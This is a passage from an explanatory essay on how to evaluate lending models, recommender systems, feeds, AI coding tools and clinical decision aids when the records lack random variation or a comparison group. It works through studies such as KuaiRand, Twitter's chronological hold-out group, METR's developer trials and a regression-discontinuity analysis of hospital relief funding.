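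Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured a related effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They trained models for several decision-makers and compared how often all the models failed the same person with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. Models trained on shared data failed the same people more often. When the models shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, the results were mixed and depended on how it was adapted. The experiments used benchmark datasets and did not count real applicants whom every lender had rejected.

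The evidence from lending itself is indirect. In both of Bücker's datasets, the credit bureau score was the best single predictor of repayment. At Lending Club, it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. Other lenders can buy bureau scores too, so their decisions may well be similar, but they can still set different cut-offs. Lending Club would have rejected an applicant with a score of 640, while a lender with a minimum of 620 might have approved the loan and shown how such people repay. A credit bureau that records both applications and loans could count how many people apply to several lenders and get no loan.

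If that number turned out to be large, random approvals could supply the missing repayment data, but lenders would have little reason to make them. A lender that approves an applicant at random bears the whole loss if the borrower defaults, while every competitor that buys the bureau's data learns from the outcome. The more similar the lenders' scores are, the more useful that outcome is to competitors, and the more each lender gains by waiting for another to make the loan.

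## Recommender systems evaluated on the clicks they caused

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or posts people see, leave the same gap in their records as scorecards do, because nobody can click on an item that the system never showed. Some platforms have filled the gap by showing people random items. They can do this with far less risk than lenders can, because showing someone a random video usually loses no more than a click.

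A recommender system chooses what people see, people click on some of it, and the platform's engineers use those clicks to train the next system and to test whether it is better. This creates a feedback loop, as when hospitals and lenders retrain a model on records that the old model influenced.

### A simulated community of 100 users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop. In their model, each user would get a fixed amount of enjoyment from each item and knows about 98% of that amount in advance. The system ranks the items, and the user picks the one with the highest value of

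known enjoyment × rank^(−0.8)

Users therefore pick the item in second place over the one in first only if it is at least 1.7 times as enjoyable, and the item in tenth place only if it is at least 6.3 times as enjoyable. Users pick one item per round and never pick the same item twice. Ten new items arrive each round.

The researchers tested six recommenders on communities of 100 users and averaged the results over ten simulated worlds. Four were simple versions of real methods, based on popularity, the user's tastes, friends' choices, or patterns in all users' choices. The fifth recommended items at random, and the sixth, an "ideal" recommender, had access to everyone's true preferences.

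The study used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users had become. The index divides the number of items both users picked by the number at least one of them picked. If two users pick ten items each and share four, the index is 4/16, or 0.25; if they share six, it is 6/14, or 0.43. The study compared each user with the one the system ranked as most similar. People with similar tastes should pick many of the same things anyway, so the study looked at how far each pair's index exceeded its value under the ideal recommender.

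When the researchers trained the systems only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. Retraining every round made users more alike than the ideal under every system except the random one, and the excess kept growing. Users paired at random also became too similar, most of all under the popularity system. The extra similarity brought no matching gain in enjoyment, and users who got less enjoyment generally resembled their neighbours more.

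This loss of variation comes from a simulation in which users give a lot of weight to an item's position, although Chaney and colleagues found similar results with other position effects. Similar picks also don't prove poor overlap, because two people can make the same picks even if both had a chance of seeing something else.

### Tests that favour the old system

Engineers often test a new recommender by setting aside some recorded clicks and checking how well it predicts them. Chaney and colleagues argue that this favours systems similar to the one that produced the records. Suppose the old system showed a blockbuster to 100 people, of whom 30 clicked, and never showed them a documentary that 60 would have clicked. A new system that recommends the blockbuster scores 30 hits, while one that recommends the documentary scores none. The researchers suspect that the same bias affects MovieLens,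 a widely used public collection of film ratings. The website behind it recommends films by finding patterns across users' ratings, so similar systems will probably do well on its data.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis measured such effects in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2020). One of their datasets, from Yahoo's music service, is unusual because, besides ordinary ratings, it includes 54,000 ratings from 5,400 users who each rated ten randomly selected songs. The table compares BPR, a model that learns to rank songs a user has rated above other songs, with MF, which learns to predict the ratings themselves. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model ranks the songs a user liked near the top.

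| Test ratings | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|
| All 62,341 ordinary ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| 57,467 ratings of 995 less popular songs | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| 4,874 ratings of the 5 most popular songs | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| 54,000 ratings of random songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR beats MF on the ordinary ratings overall, but only because of five songs. MF is better on the other 995 and on the ratings of randomly chosen songs. In the MovieLens data, four films with 1% of the test ratings reversed the ranking of another pair of models. MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films, so nobody can check which of those two models was better.

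Each model does better in one group, so the overall result depends on how much weight each group gets. This differs from the textbook form of Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every group but worse overall. The standard score gave the five songs more weight than their 8% share of the ratings. Jadidinejad and colleagues propose scoring the groups separately and weighting each by its share, which gives 0.249 for BPR and 0.256 for MF.

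They then ranked 104 models with each method and compared the rankings with the one from random ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. On the Yahoo data, the correlation was 0.62 for the standard test and 0.71 for the proposed one. On a small dataset about shopping for coats, the figures were 0.20 and 0.28. Ignoring the most popular items worked better than either test on the coat data, at 0.51, but on the Yahoo data it did worse than the standard test when only the top five recommendations counted. Weighting ratings by estimated propensities was not significantly better than the standard test on either dataset. The researchers had to use the number of ratings each item received to estimate how often the old system had shown it, which mixes up exposure and genuine popularity.

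### Random training data can make recommendations more alike

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, tested whether the feedback loop itself makes recommendations more uniform. They simulated one system that retrained on ratings of its own recommendations and another that retrained on ratings of randomly chosen items. Both systems recommended the items they predicted users would like, so the comparison isolated the effect of the training data.

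In a simulation based on real MovieLens ratings, the feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike than random training data did, but the reverse was true in a re-creation of the simulation that Chaney and colleagues had used. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can reduce homogeneity, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback does.

This is consistent with the finding that repeatedly retrained systems made users more alike than ideal recommendations would. The earlier study had no system that learned from random data, so it could not show how much of the extra similarity came from the feedback loop. The later study also used a different measure, comparing the recommendations of every pair of users rather than the items that users had picked.

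The loop's effect on accuracy was more consistent. Krauth and colleagues also tried a correction that gives more weight to a rating if the system was unlikely to recommend the item. On randomly selected test ratings, the corrected system was more accurate than the uncorrected one in both settings, and training on random data was better still in most cases. The correction requires a version of the overlap condition, in which every item must have had some chance of being recommended to every user at some point.

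### What random recommendations cost a fashion shop

A platform can create the variation needed for evaluation by letting a random rule choose some of its recommendations. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published records from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned either a random rule or a learning algorithm to choose the three items a user saw. About 10% of the 26.7 million recorded recommendations came from the random rule.

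The algorithm, called Thompson sampling, estimates each item's click rate and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a plausible click rate at random for each item and shows the items with the highest draws, so promising items appear often and items with little data are still shown sometimes.

| Items on offer | Random recommendations | Click rate, random | Click rate, algorithm | Clicks lost to randomness |
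|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,374,327 | 0.35% | 0.50% | about 2,100 |
| Men's | 452,949 | 0.51% | 0.67% | about 700 |
| Women's | 864,585 | 0.48% | 0.64% | about 1,400 |

At these rates, the shop lost about 4,200 clicks by showing random recommendations, or just under 3% of what it would have received from the algorithm alone. In return, it learned how people respond to every item, including those the algorithm rarely showed.

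The records also contain the probability, or propensity, of each item appearing in each position. An analyst doesn't have to estimate these probabilities, as one must with doctors' decisions. Hidden confounding isn't a problem either, because the items were chosen at random using only these probabilities.

Because both rules ran at the same time, Saito and colleagues could check off-policy evaluation against real results. They used the algorithm's records to estimate the random rule's click rate, and the actual rate was 0.35% for the full range of items. With 300,000 records, the inverse-propensity estimator was typically off by 0.05 percentage points, and the best method they tried was off by 0.03. With 10,000 records, the inverse-propensity estimator was off by 0.19 points, more than the 0.15-point difference between the two rules. Which method worked best also depended on the amount of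 data.

About 14,000 random recommendations would have measured the random rule's click rate as precisely as the inverse-propensity estimator did with 300,000 of the algorithm's records. But the shop gets the algorithm's records without giving up any clicks, and can reuse them to evaluate many other rules.

The shop had no more than 80 items, so even a week of random recommendations showed each one thousands of times. The analysis also assumes that clicks on an item do not depend on the items beside it, which Saito and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

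### Random videos among 32 million

On a platform with millions of items, random recommendations cover a much smaller share of them. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, inserted random videos into people's feeds from 22 April to 8 May 2022. According to *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), each time the system recommended a list of videos to a selected user, it had a fixed probability of replacing one with a random draw from a pool of 7,583.

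The published data contain 1.19 million random insertions and 322 million ordinary recommendations, so about 0.4% of the total was random. The random insertions came from a pool of only about 7,600 of the 32 million videos in the data, and each video in the pool was inserted about 156 times on average. Gao and colleagues kept only users who had seen at least ten random videos, which left 27,285 of more than 200,000, so the data probably overrepresent heavy users.

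Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used the insertions to check a common statistic, which is how much of a video people watch on average in each of 38 content categories. They limited the comparison to 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both kinds of record. This left 467,919 random insertions and 180,645 ordinary recommendations.

These users watched 34% of a video on average when the system had recommended it and 13% when it was chosen at random. Ordinary records therefore greatly overstate how much people would watch if the system did not choose who sees what. They are more reliable for ranking the categories. The ranking from ordinary records had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from randomly chosen videos, and the two shared seven of their top ten categories.

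A small amount of random traffic can also help correct the ordinary records. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for each category in late April and used it to adjust the figures for the first eight days of May. The average error fell from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5, compared with 5.3 for a single correction across all categories. But accurate averages do not guarantee better decisions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between users instead, they found no reliable improvement in the choice of the top five, ten or twenty categories.

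The data still lacked support in several places. Of the 7,274 videos that these users saw at random, 1,788 never appeared among their ordinary recommendations in the audited data, so the ordinary records contain no evidence on how these users respond to them. Videos outside the pool were never shown at random. Kuaishou has not disclosed the probability of inserting a random video, and the data do not show where in the list it appeared or which video it replaced. Without this information, analysts cannot calculate the full propensities or separate the effect of a video from that of its position.

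Even a complete set of propensities may not be enough for an accurate evaluation. In a simulation with weak overlap, Zhang and colleagues knew every propensity exactly, but after weighting, 60,000 records provided only as much information as about 3,200 equally weighted ones. Collecting five times as many records per user cut the error by about half.

### Items that the second stage can never test

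Large platforms cannot score every item for every user, so they usually choose in two stages. A candidate generator quickly reduces millions of items to a short list, and a ranker then selects which of these to show. If the generator leaves out an item, the ranker cannot show it, so randomizing the ranking will not reveal whether users would have liked it.

Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, extends the usual weighting of records to such systems:

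weight = (π₁ × π₂) / (μ₁ × μ₂)

μ₁ is the probability that the old system used a certain generator, μ₂ is the probability that its ranker then chose a certain item, and π₁ and π₂ are the same probabilities for the new system. Suppose a platform uses a generator of popular films 95% of the time and one of rarer films 5% of the time. When it uses the second generator, the ranker shows a particular documentary in 20% of cases, so the documentary appears in 1% of all cases. To evaluate a new system that always shows it, an analyst would have to give each of those records a weight of 100, and a million records would provide about as much information as 10,000 collected under the new system. If the old system had never used the second generator, no records would show the documentary, so the analyst would have none to weight.

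Engineers often evaluate a generator separately from the rest of the system, for example by counting how many of the items people are known to have clicked appear on its short list. Chapagain proves that choosing a generator this way can make the overall system arbitrarily poor. For example, a generator that selects rarer films may score badly on past clicks but still give the ranker better films to show.

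The proposed remedy estimates how well each candidate system would perform and subtracts a penalty if the estimate relies on rare records. This protects a platform from launching a system because of a few lucky clicks. However, the penalty is smallest for systems that resemble the old one, so a platform that relied on it alone would collect little evidence about different systems. Kuaishou avoided this problem for the 7,583 videos in its pool by inserting them directly into finished lists, bypassing the candidate generator.

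### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter began ranking posts with machine learning in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1% of accounts worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. These accounts were a hold-out group, meaning people who don't receive an algorithm's output so that they can serve as a comparison. New accounts also had a 1% chance of being assigned to the group, and assignments lasted for the life of the account. By 2020 the group had nearly 2 million daily active accounts.

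*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021; published in *PNAS* in 2022) compared a control group that had a chronological feed with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Twitter did not train its ranking models on the control group's data, but it routinely tested the models' predictions on that data and used the results to decide which features to launch. These tests were less prone to favour the existing system, because it had not ranked the posts that control users saw. However, they provided little evidence about posts from strangers, because the chronological feed generally did not include them, while the ranked feed could.

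The study covers posts by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. It measures how much the ranked feed increased their reach:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached) / (share of control users reached) − 1

If a party's posts reached 10% of control users and 20% of users with the ranked feed, the amplification would be 100%. Ranking amplified every major party the study compared. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

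Individual politicians' amplification was not significantly related to their party. Both findings can be true, because a party's total reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start but did not keep them separate. Control users followed people with the ranked feed, who retweeted posts the algorithm had shown them. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups more alike, so the true effects of ranking are probably larger than the measured ones. They also point out that control users still got algorithmic recommendations in search, notifications and other parts of Twitter. Some people in the ranked group had switched to the chronological feed for a time but were still counted as part of it.

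The ranked feed kept changing, partly because Twitter used differences between the groups to improve it. The results therefore describe the algorithm as it was in mid-2020, not a fixed treatment that began in 2016. They compare that algorithm with an unranked feed, so they cannot show whether a different ranking would have treated the parties more evenly.

Twitter was still running the experiment when the study first came out in October 2021, but it is unclear what happened to the control group after that. Ordinary users can also select a chronological feed. According to Fortune (2023), Twitter brought this option back in 2018 after complaints, and in 2022 and January 2023 it made the recommended feed more prominent and then backed down. People who choose the chronological feed may differ from other users in many ways, so they cannot replace a randomly chosen group.

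Outside researchers can still make some comparisons. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm with tweets from a chronological feed. Readers rated the algorithm's selection 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.47 standard deviations angrier. Such ratings show how two feeds differ at one point in time. To learn how years of ranking change whom people follow and what they post, researchers would need users who had spent years without a ranked feed, as Twitter's control group had.

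## Programmers who would not work without AI

People in a trial of AI tools have to agree to work without them, whereas Twitter could assign accounts to its control group. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found enough willing programmers for such a trial in early 2025. When it repeated the experiment later that year, more programmers refused to work without AI, and others kept some of their work out of the trial.

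### From 19% slower to an unreliable estimate

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and then a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. They received $150 an hour. The researchers measured

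change in time = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

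The main problem was that developers did not want to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The withheld tasks had no chance of being assigned to the unaided group, so the trial lacked overlap for them, even though a coin flip assigned every task it included.

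### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to half an hour each and the other 70 to 1.9 hours each.

| AI-suited tasks withheld | Tasks in the trial | Average time by hand | Average time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 hours | 1.48 hours | 26% |
| 15 of 30 | 85 | 2 hours | 1.65 hours | 17% |
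| All 30 | 70 | 2 hours | 1.90 hours | 5% |

The 5% estimate is correct for the 70 tasks in the trial but far too low for the developers' work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the figure for all their work.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to the unaided group, and one finished none of them. This distorts the comparison even among submitted tasks. Suppose each group has 50 tasks, half of which would take one hour by hand and half three, and AI cuts the time for each task by 20%. The averages are then 2 hours by hand and 1.6 hours with AI. If developers abandon ten of the three-hour tasks in the unaided group, the average for the finished tasks in that group drops to 1.75 hours, and the measured saving drops to about 9%.

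METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, though it considers the unfinished tasks a less serious problem than the withheld ones. It also doubts the accuracy of the times recorded for developers who ran several AI agents at once, because they often worked on something else while an agent was busy.

The size of the bias from the withheld tasks is unknown. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not of tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were withheld. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of time overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI helps. But if the withheld tasks made up a quarter of all work and AI saved 12% on them too, including them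 would raise the overall figure only to 7.5%. The bias would be large only if AI saved much more time on the withheld tasks, as in the developer's example of 2 hours against 20. Developers may be mistaken about such savings, as the first trial showed.

### The pay cut

Lower pay is another possible reason for the refusals. A developer who values an hour of free time at $100 gains $50 from each extra hour of unaided work at the old rate of $150, but loses $50 at the new rate of $50. Such a developer might have started to withhold slow tasks even if the tools had not improved.

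METR acknowledges that the pay cut probably contributed, but concludes from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The trial cannot separate the two because pay and tools changed together. Offering the old rate to a random half of new recruits would show how much of the problem higher pay can solve. Willingness to work without AI also depends on the setting. For example, clinicians in recent trials in Kenya and New York accepted random assignment.

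### Other ways to find a baseline

METR proposed six alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would persuade more people to follow the rules but would cost more. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but it would deter more developers from joining and make real effects harder to detect. Giving all participants the same fixed task would prevent them from withholding it, though the result might not apply to ordinary work. Becker and colleagues had let developers choose their own tasks because they found earlier experiments too artificial.

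The other three proposals, which do not require a group working without AI, are to study records of how people use AI, ask people how much it helps, and test what AI agents can do alone.

METR has since published results from several of these approaches. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of METR's technical staff did their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they could have without AI. The analysis treats this range as a soft upper bound, since people who finish some tasks ten times as fast probably do not produce ten times as much value.

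In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may be partly because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. The nominal time saving is large, but without AI the researcher might never have built the dashboard. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) therefore distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value. Even if every developer were happy to work by hand, a trial would have no natural unaided comparison for the dashboard.

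The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew that developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The survey does give a rough idea of how much researchers might have to pay people to work without AI, since the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical, and suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month. METR also warns that randomised trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

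METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided asking anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers can keep using this design as long as people accept an older model, but it measures progress from one model to the next. To calculate the total gain over unaided work, they would also need to know how much the older model helped on the same task.

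Earlier progress can also serve as a baseline. According to METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Developers already had AI tools during the earlier period, so it is not an unaided baseline either. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

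The essay *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long a set of tasks would take without AI, then timing people who do them with each new model. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take an unaided programmer in 2022 80 hours. Using estimates would be much cheaper than paying people to do the tasks without AI, but any error in them would carry over into every later result.

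Companies still adopt AI at different times, which allows some comparisons without a trial. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the staggered adoption of coding assistants and agents at 718 firms. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output rose less. With agents, this was because code review became a bottleneck. Such studies avoid the problem of individual developers withholding tasks, but firms that adopt early may differ from those that wait. They also need some firms that still lack the tools.

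### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Even if people agree to work without AI, they may not perform as they would have if they had never used it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced a tool that highlights possible polyps on the screen. According to a review by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the date of each examination then determined whether doctors used the tool. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

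The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Without AI, they found them in 226 of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). This drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points if the examinations are treated as independent, although the same doctors did many of them. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%).

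The apparent effect of the tool therefore depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 3 points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but 3 points lower than before the tool arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but the conflict between them would matter in a larger study too. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have favoured AI because regular exposure to it had worsened the doctors' unaided work.

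The study was observational and had no group of doctors who never received the tool, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the drop. The Decoder notes that it covered only one AI system and 19 highly experienced doctors. The drop was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates, which surprised the researchers, according to The Hospitalist. But if some of those centres had started high by chance, their rates would have tended to fall anyway.

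Romańczyk told Michigan Public (2025) that the cause is uncertain, but that doctors may be subconsciously waiting for the software's green box and paying less attention. If so, their attention might recover after a longer period without the tool. The study could not test this, because the doctors kept using AI on other days.

### Opioid prescribing after a hidden promotion ended

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, followed doctors for up to three years after a decision aid disappeared. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the medical software company Practice Fusion showed doctors pain alerts that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had secretly paid for. The alerts looked like neutral medical information but offered opioid therapy as an option regardless of the patient's condition. They were much simpler than modern AI and were meant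 to sell drugs, so doctors may respond differently to honest advice.

The study compares 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other products. The table shows the average number of Medicare claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, the type that Purdue wanted to promote.

| Doctors' software | 2013–2015, before the alerts | 2016–2018, with the alerts | 2019–2021, after the alerts |
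|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other products | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed less over time as regulators warned about addiction, but Practice Fusion's users cut back less. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the alerts led to 5.9% more claims in 2016–2018 and 11.6% more in 2019–2021. The later average is higher because the difference grew gradually while the alerts were running and then levelled off.

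Addicted patients who kept asking for the drugs probably don't explain the pattern. The affected doctors were prescribing to more patients, not larger amounts to each one, and the effect was similar among doctors who had new patients because they had moved or changed employer. The effect was smaller in states where Practice Fusion's 2020 legal settlement attracted more attention, which suggests that doctors can partly correct such a habit once they learn of the manipulation.

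The software was not assigned at random, and Practice Fusion's users had prescribed fewer of these drugs to begin with, so they may have had less room to cut back. However, the two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the alerts, and the alerts had no significant effect on short-acting opioids, which they did not promote.

After the alerts were removed, claims fell by 4.2 per doctor among Practice Fusion's users and by 5.1 among other doctors. An evaluator with records only from 2016 onwards could easily have concluded from the smaller drop that the alerts had been holding prescribing down. Li and Zhou could avoid this mistake because their records began in 2013 and more than 90% of the doctors in their sample used other software. If every practice had used Practice Fusion, the general decline in opioid prescribing would have hidden the alerts' effect.

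## Learning from fixed rules in hospital relief funding and pretrial release

A single program that made every decision would leave no comparison group, but it would also remove a serious source of error, which is that doctors act on things nobody records, such as the frailty in the 10,000-patient example. Because a program can use only the data it receives, a hospital that keeps those data has a record of everything that influenced each decision.

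*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) describes algorithmic decisions as natural experiments. Two patients with the same inputs may differ in frailty, but that difference cannot have affected the program's decision. By this argument, wider use of algorithms should make evaluation easier.

Fixed rules are hard to learn from because they leave no overlap. Everyone with the same inputs gets the same recommendation, so every propensity is 0 or 1 and no patient has an exact counterpart who got the other treatment. Narita and Yata use near matches instead.

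### Just above and just below a cut-off

Suppose a program recommends a drug to patients with a risk score of at least 40 out of 100. A patient who scores 41 and one who scores 39 are nearly alike, but only the first gets the recommendation. Economists call a comparison of patients just above and just below the cutoff a regression discontinuity design. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists it among the methods researchers have used to study risk assessments in courts.

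With a single score, anyone can see where the cut-off is. A machine-learning model may use 100 inputs, and its recommendation may switch along a boundary that nobody can draw. Narita and Yata locate the boundary by running the program on invented cases:

1. Rescale the inputs so that distances along each of them are comparable.
2. For each real case, invent many cases whose inputs lie within a small distance δ of the real ones, and run the program on all of them.
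3. Calculate the share of invented cases that get the recommendation. Narita and Yata call this the approximate propensity score.
4. Drop every real case with a share of 0 or 1, because the program gives all its neighbours the same recommendation.
5. Among the remaining cases, compare the outcomes of those with and without the recommendation, adjusting for the share. Divide the difference by the effect of the recommendation on treatment.

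In symbols, the share is

p(x; δ) = average of A(x*) over all x* within distance δ of x

where A(x*) is the probability that the program recommends the drug to someone with inputs x*. If δ is 2 points, a patient who scores 41 has neighbours from 39 to 43. Three-quarters of them are above the cut-off, so the share is 0.75. For a patient who scores 39 it is 0.25, and for one who scores 60 it is 1, so that patient drops out.

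The method assumes that average outcomes do not jump at the boundary for some other reason. If that holds, the estimate approaches the true effect for cases at the boundary as the data grow and δ shrinks. Narita and Yata point out that almost every program has such a boundary, unless it recommends the same thing to everyone.

Some programs randomize certain decisions, which makes the propensities usable away from the boundary too. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) argues that knowing these propensities exactly is a real advantage. They are hard to estimate from records when a program has many inputs and small changes in those inputs alter the probabilities a lot.

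Narita and Yata simulated such a mixture with 10,000 people and 100 inputs. The program decided at random for 1% of people and followed a machine-learning model for the rest. The true effect was 0.56, and analysing only the random 1% gave a typical error of 0.37. With δ at 0.25, the method also used people near the model's boundary, for a total of about 2,600, and the typical error fell to about 0.15. However, a wider neighbourhood compares people who are less alike, so the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time at this δ, and only 19% of the time at a δ of 1.

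### Relief money for American hospitals

Narita and Yata applied the method to $10 billion that the US government set aside in 2020 for hospitals serving poor patients. A hospital qualified if it met three conditions:

- its "disproportionate patient percentage", a measure of how much of its care goes to low-income patients, was at least 20.2%;
- it provided at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed each year;
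- its profit margin was 3% or less.

The payment rose with the first percentage and the number of beds, from a minimum of $5 million to a maximum of $50 million. The researchers wanted to know whether the money let hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients. The table shows the estimated effect of each extra $1 million on the number of adult inpatients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 in the week from 31 July 2020.

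| Comparison | Hospitals | Extra patients per $1 million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals, no adjustment | 3,532 | 5.58 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| All hospitals, adjusted for the three criteria | 3,532 | 3.25 | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| Near the cut-offs, δ = 0.05 | 392 | −3.10 | −12.9 to 6.7 |
| Near the cut-offs, δ = 0.1 | 719 | −2.91 | −9.9 to 4.1 |
| Near the cut-offs, δ = 0.25 | 1,389 | 0.15 | −3.0 to 3.3 |

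The counts are totals over seven days, so 5.58 means about 0.8 extra patients on an average day. The unadjusted figure is still hard to believe, because eligible hospitals got about $14 million each on average, and at that rate the money would account for 77 of their average weekly total of 137. Narita and Yata conclude that the funding had little or no effect, and that the money went to hospitals with more COVID-19 patients.

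Part of this bias comes from hospital size rather than a hidden reason. Large hospitals got more money and would have had more patients even without it, but the adjustment for the three criteria did not account for the number of beds.

The evidence for "no effect" is weaker than the change in the estimates suggests. At a δ of 0.1, hospitals on the two sides of the cut-offs were broadly similar, and the interval excludes 5.58 but not 3.25. At 0.25, the interval is much narrower, but the hospitals clearly differed across the cut-offs, for example by 5 percentage points in profit margin. The study therefore gives good reason to reject the largest estimate, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

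### Where the cut-off stops helping

The result applies to hospitals that barely qualified or barely missed out. At a δ of 0.05, that was 485 of the 4,633 hospitals in the study. These hospitals had 206 beds on average, compared with 144 for all hospitals, and lost 3% of their revenue, compared with 7% for all eligible hospitals. The money may have helped hospitals with larger losses more.

For the same reason, a cut-off would not have helped in the 10,000-patient example. Those patients are alike in everything that matters and the software recommends treatment A to all of them, so no cut-off would separate them. A lender also cannot use its cut-off to learn about repayment, because it has no repayment records for anyone just below the cut-off.

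When people override the program, hidden reasons again affect who gets treated. If doctors withhold the drug from frail patients who score 41, comparing patients who got the drug with those who did not is confounded again, even near the cut-off. Narita and Yata avoid this problem by comparing patients according to what the program recommended, much as researchers can compare firms according to which patent examiner they were assigned.

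As with the examiners, the recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. If a high score also leads nurses to check on a patient more often, the estimate includes the benefit of the checks.

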